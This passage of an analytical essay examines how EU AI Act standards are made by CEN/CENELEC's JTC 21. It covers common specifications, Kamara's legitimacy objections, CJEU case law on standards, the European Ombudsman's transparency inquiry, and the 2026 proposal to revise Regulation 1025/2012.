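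The Commission must inform the committee of member states on standardisation that it considers the conditions met, and must consult the advisory forum while drafting. ENISA, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI are permanent members of that forum, so the three standardisation bodies help advise on the replacement for their own late or inadequate standard. A committee of member-state representatives then votes on the text. Once a harmonised standard on the same requirements has been cited, the Commission must repeal the specifications.

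A system that follows common specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a cited standard. But a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution meets the legal requirements "to a level at least equivalent". Article 40 sets no such rule for standards, so a provider that doesn't follow one has to prove only that it complies with the law. Common specifications are therefore closer to binding rules and leave companies less freedom than standards do, but they avoid the outcome Kamara feared in her dissertation, a private body holding public power.

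The Omnibus left Article 41 unchanged, but its recitals give the "delayed availability of standards, common specifications, and alternative guidance" as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Only the Commission can adopt common specifications. In its reply to an inquiry the European Ombudsman opened in September 2025, it wrote that it was not planning any "at this stage". It preferred to support JTC 21 and possibly fill gaps with guidance, but would reconsider if the finished standards turned out to be inadequate.

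The best argument for using Article 41 more readily is that some choices are political rather than technical. Face recognition software may produce more false matches for one ethnic group than for another. Engineers can measure the difference, but deciding how much of a difference a stadium may accept is a matter of equal treatment, and consensus among the experts who happen to attend a committee is a weak basis for that decision. Under Article 41, the Commission, which answers to the European Parliament, drafts the specifications, member states vote on the draft, and anyone can read the adopted text without paying.

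However, Article 41 lacks several safeguards of ordinary standard-setting. Any interested party can comment on a draft European standard during a public enquiry, and the drafters must seek consensus. For common specifications, the only stakeholders the Commission must consult are those in the advisory forum. The Commission could choose to consult more widely, so this defect is easier to repair than a standards committee's lack of a public mandate. Expertise is a harder problem. A dozen officials can review drafts written by hundreds of specialists, but writing a usable test for robustness or bias from scratch is much more difficult, and the Commission would probably need many of the same specialists.

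Guidance is quicker to produce, but it is a poor substitute when a company needs legal certainty, because it gives no presumption of conformity and does not count as a standard or a common specification under Article 43. The stadium company could follow the guidance in full and would still need a notified body.

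## Objections to leaving the detail to CEN and CENELEC, 2024 to 2026

Kamara set out her main objections to the present system in two works on cybersecurity. In her 2024 article *European cybersecurity standardisation*, she asked whether the system suits its role under the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements, such as routers and apps. She answered that standards can support the law only if they are written in an inclusive and open way, which in her view requires CEN, CENELEC and ETSI to work together.

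In her Luxembourg lecture of November 2025, Kamara added the legal objection that private standards acquire legal force, which she called "juridification" after Schepel, without the matching safeguards. Her slides list a lack of judicial review, no liability for standards bodies when a bad standard leads to a defective product, and doubts about transparency and representation. The lecture was mainly about cybersecurity, but Kamara also discussed a complaint about the AI Act standards and considered it relevant to standardisation requests under all EU digital laws.

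The Commission asked CEN, CENELEC and ETSI for the Cyber Resilience Act standards in February 2025, but it asked only CEN and CENELEC for the AI Act standards. The first Cyber Resilience Act standard came out on 18 November 2026, 21 months after the request, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The first AI Act standard took about three years. This is weak evidence that cooperation among the three organisations speeds up the work, because the cybersecurity committees could build on decades of work on information security.

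### When a voluntary standard binds

Technical standards are voluntary by definition. Kamara used *Fra.bo*, a case about copper pipe fittings, to question how voluntary they are in practice. DVGW, the German certification body, added a 3,000-hour test to its standard while it was dealing with Fra.bo's application. It also refused test results from a laboratory it had not accredited. DVGW argued that the rules on the free movement of goods did not bind a private association. The Court of Justice disagreed, because German law presumed that certified fittings were compliant and because manufacturers had no realistic alternative to certification.

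*Stichting Rookpreventie* concerned ISO standards that EU tobacco law requires manufacturers to use when measuring cigarette emissions. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation objected to the measurement methods, and the Court held that standards made compulsory by legislation bind the public only if they have been published in the Official Journal. The AI Act contains no comparable duty to use a JTC 21 standard, so *Fra.bo* is the closer analogy.

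In *James Elliott* (2016), an Irish builder sued its supplier for breach of contract after stone containing more sulphur than a harmonised standard allowed damaged the floors of a building. The Court of Justice held that a cited standard forms part of EU law, because its content determines whether a product benefits from the presumption of conformity. However, the standard did not bind the Irish court in deciding how or when the builder had to prove the defect. By the same reasoning, a company that buys faulty recruitment software could probably win a contract claim even if the supplier had followed every AI Act standard.

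### Judicial review and liability

Kamara's claim that judicial review is missing is too broad if it covers all review by courts. The Court accepted in *James Elliott* that it could interpret a cited standard, so a national judge who is unsure about a clause of EN 18286 can ask the Court what it means. *Fra.bo* also allows courts to test the conduct of a private standards body against the rules on free movement.

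But these rulings are little help to people whom a standard protects badly. A job applicant rejected by biased software would complain that the standard demanded too little, whereas Fra.bo complained that one demanded too much. The applicant would do best to challenge the Commission's decision to cite the standard, since that is an act of an EU institution. To challenge it directly, a private person must normally show that the decision concerns them directly and individually, which is very hard for a job applicant or a campaign group. The other route is to sue in a national court and have the judge ask the Court of Justice whether the decision is valid. Kamara's objection is therefore much stronger for the people affected by AI systems than for the companies that sell those systems.

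Responsibility for the content is also unclear. In *James Elliott* the Court relied partly on the Commission's role in initiating, managing and monitoring the work. Yet in January 2025 the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying, that it was not responsible for the technical content. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, asked how the two positions were compatible. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission accepted a duty of "detailed monitoring" and said that seven of its officials were following JTC 21. It maintained that it may not interfere with the technical substance if the committee follows the procedure and the text complies with the law.

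That distinction is hard to apply to a limit on biased results, because the number the committee chooses may determine whether the standard complies with the law. The Commission has to judge that number before citing the standard anyway, so it cannot really leave the substance to the committee.

*James Elliott* is no answer to Kamara's point about liability, because the builder sued the supplier, not CEN. A person harmed by a bad standard could try to sue a standards body for negligence under national law, but they would have to show what the committee did wrong, and CEN and CENELEC's rules keep the committee's working documents confidential. The provider of the AI system is still responsible for compliance, so the victim could usually sue the provider instead.

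### Access to the text

Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect commercial interests, including copyright, and the General Court upheld the refusal. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in March 2024, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure. It reasoned that cited standards form part of EU law, that the rule of law requires free access to the law, and that nobody can challenge a presumption of conformity without reading the standard it is based on.

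On 27 September 2024 the Commission decided to grant requests for access to standards, including some belonging to ISO and IEC. Both organisations asked the General Court to annul the decision (case T-631/24). They deny that there is an overriding public interest, complain that the Commission did not consult them, and claim compensation for the loss of their intellectual property. The case was still pending when Kamara gave her lecture. It matters most for European standards that reproduce international ones, and less for EN 18286, because CEN and CENELEC wrote that standard themselves.

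The Commission accepts that it must disclose cited standards. On that view, anyone has been able to request EN 18286 since its citation in October 2026. The Commission does not accept that it must disclose drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, which have no legal effect, and says that doing so would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. The commercial argument has some merit, because the national members sell the standards and the income helps fund the system. But on the Commission's view, the ruling gives outsiders the text only after the committee has made its choices. Before that, they have only the public enquiry, which does not show them how the committee arrived at its draft.

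### Who takes part in JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the AI standards and that the Commission was doing too little about it. It wanted the Commission to publish the minutes and the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests.

The group had examined a sample of JTC 21's members. An unsigned online article, *Big tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, reports 23 members from academia (16%) and 13 from civil society (9%). The Commission cited a survey that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. According to the survey, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts.

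These figures may not contradict each other, because the Commission's total includes two more categories. Their meaning depends largely on who counts as independent. A self-employed consultant might count as independent in the survey while working for a technology company, which is why Corporate Europe Observatory wanted consultants to name their clients. The survey results are on an internal platform, and the Commission gave no breakdown and acknowledged that it has no official statistics. The platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, so even Commission officials cannot look up who employs them. A code of conduct also restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation.

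The Commission defended a central role for industry, arguing that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. This is a good reason to involve engineers from AI companies, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much protection other people should get.

Headcounts also miss differences in influence. All four Annex III organisations follow JTC 21, and some hold important posts:

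- Small Business Standards, for small firms, chairs the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.
- ETUC, the trade union confederation, leads the task group on inclusiveness.
- ANEC, for consumers, has experts in every working group and recently began to co-chair the inclusiveness group.
- ECOS, for the environment, mostly monitors the work.

These organisations have some influence, since a chair can affect the agenda and pace of a working group, but their resources are small. EU funding for all their standardisation work, not only on AI, ranges from an average of €366,000 a year for ETUC to €1.65 million for Small Business Standards. The Commission lists long procedures, the cost of taking part and the governance of the standards bodies among the main difficulties these organisations face.

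In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure to make up for the delay in the AI standards. They allowed small drafting groups to finish the most delayed texts, and allowed a standard to be published directly after a positive enquiry vote, without the separate formal vote of the national bodies that normally follows. The Annex III organisations could not vote at that stage anyway, but the national bodies lose their last chance to reject a text after it has been changed in response to comments. The small groups are probably the greater problem for civil society, because an organisation without a seat sees the text only once others have worked out the compromises. However, companies needed the standards quickly, and hundreds of experts had not finished them on time.

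### The Ombudsman's decision

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, answered the Commission in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026). She praised the detail of its reply but said that important transparency issues remained. She pointed out that the Court had ruled only on finished standards and had not decided whether the public interest might also require disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. This is a fair answer to the Commission, which had argued that drafts could stay closed because the ruling did not address them.

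Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) gives three reasons: the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable during the process, it meaningfully reviews the substance of the finished standards, and it was working to increase civil society participation. Anjinho also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Two days later, her office published a news item, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), whose headline mentions that request but not the finding.

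The Ombudsman's decision counts against both the complaint and the view that the Commission simply approves what industry writes. But she can examine only EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private bodies. Her finding that the Commission behaved properly is therefore compatible with Kamara's doubts about whether the drafting itself is open and representative.

The Commission had rejected the proposal to apply the rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and the Commission argued that this would exclude every expert from a company that sells AI. That is a convincing objection to banning conflicts of interest, but not to disclosing them, because JTC 21 could keep its industry experts and still publish who employs them. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN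 and CENELEC's business model.

### Whether more public control would help

In *The Commission strikes back*, a reply to Kamara's article and to one by Marta Cantero Gamito on the AI Act, Kanevskaia (2024) argued that the Commission was using concerns about ETSI's legitimacy and procedures to gain authority over technology. Kanevskaia also argued that tighter control could harm both the EU's position in global technology and the legitimacy of European standardisation.

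The 2022 amendment reserved key decisions for national bodies. If such changes reduce companies' influence in ETSI, companies may take their best work to organisations outside Europe, and the EU would then control standards that fewer people use. Private bodies also owe part of their authority to participants reaching agreement without a government dictating the result. Kanevskaia's argument is strongest against changes in who votes or decides. It is much weaker against publishing minutes and affiliations, which would not change who makes the decisions.

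Gornet and Maxwell raise a different objection, which better procedure would not resolve. They argue that standards cannot certify respect for fundamental rights. Whether an interference with a right is lawful usually depends on its purpose, the people affected and the alternatives, which a court weighs case by case. Even a standard that measures the stadium software's errors well cannot establish in advance that using the software on a particular crowd is justified.

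One correct reply is that the presumption of conformity covers only the requirements of the AI Act, so a court can still find discrimination under equality law. But the two are hard to separate, because the Act's rules on risk management require providers to deal with risks to fundamental rights, so a standard on risk management must address those risks too. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, proposed that the EU should bar the use of standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights, and should make its laws substantive enough to leave standards bodies little discretion. The second proposal returns to the idea behind the 1985 resolution, and would require legislators to settle questions that they left open in the AI Act.

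### The revision of Regulation 1025/2012

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012, mainly to speed up standard-setting. The Commission wants to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). In *Norme tecniche per le imprese, la proposta di regolamento*, Bonini (2026) reported expected savings of €300 million a year. The proposal would set clearer deadlines, clarify when the Commission can use common specifications, and let standards organisations other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI contribute.

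The proposal also addresses some of the objections about legitimacy. Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026) lists new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness, measures on access to standards, and a new post of Chief Standardisation Officer. Adach wrote for OpenForum Europe, which welcomed the proposal and expects open-source organisations to benefit. SMEunited, an association of small businesses, was more critical and warned in a sponsored text, EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), that the proposal could reduce the role of small firms in standardisation to supporting EU legislation.

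Kamara gave her lecture eleven months before the proposal, while the Commission was still consulting. Her slides listed voting rights, free access to standards and a guaranteed minimum share for particular interests, but these were the Commission's options, not her recommendations. Her own, more general advice was to be cautious when using standards in law, to review their quality thoroughly, and to remember that technical expertise is far from neutral.

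The Commission's proposal could reopen the dispute over drafts, because it would let companies use interim outputs of the standards process to support conformity. This would help when a final standard is late. But the Commission has defended keeping drafts confidential because they have no legal effect, and that defence is much weaker if an unfinished text can help a company show that it complies with the law. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the proposal. Until a new regulation applies, CEN and CENELEC will continue to write the remaining AI Act standards under the 2012 rules.
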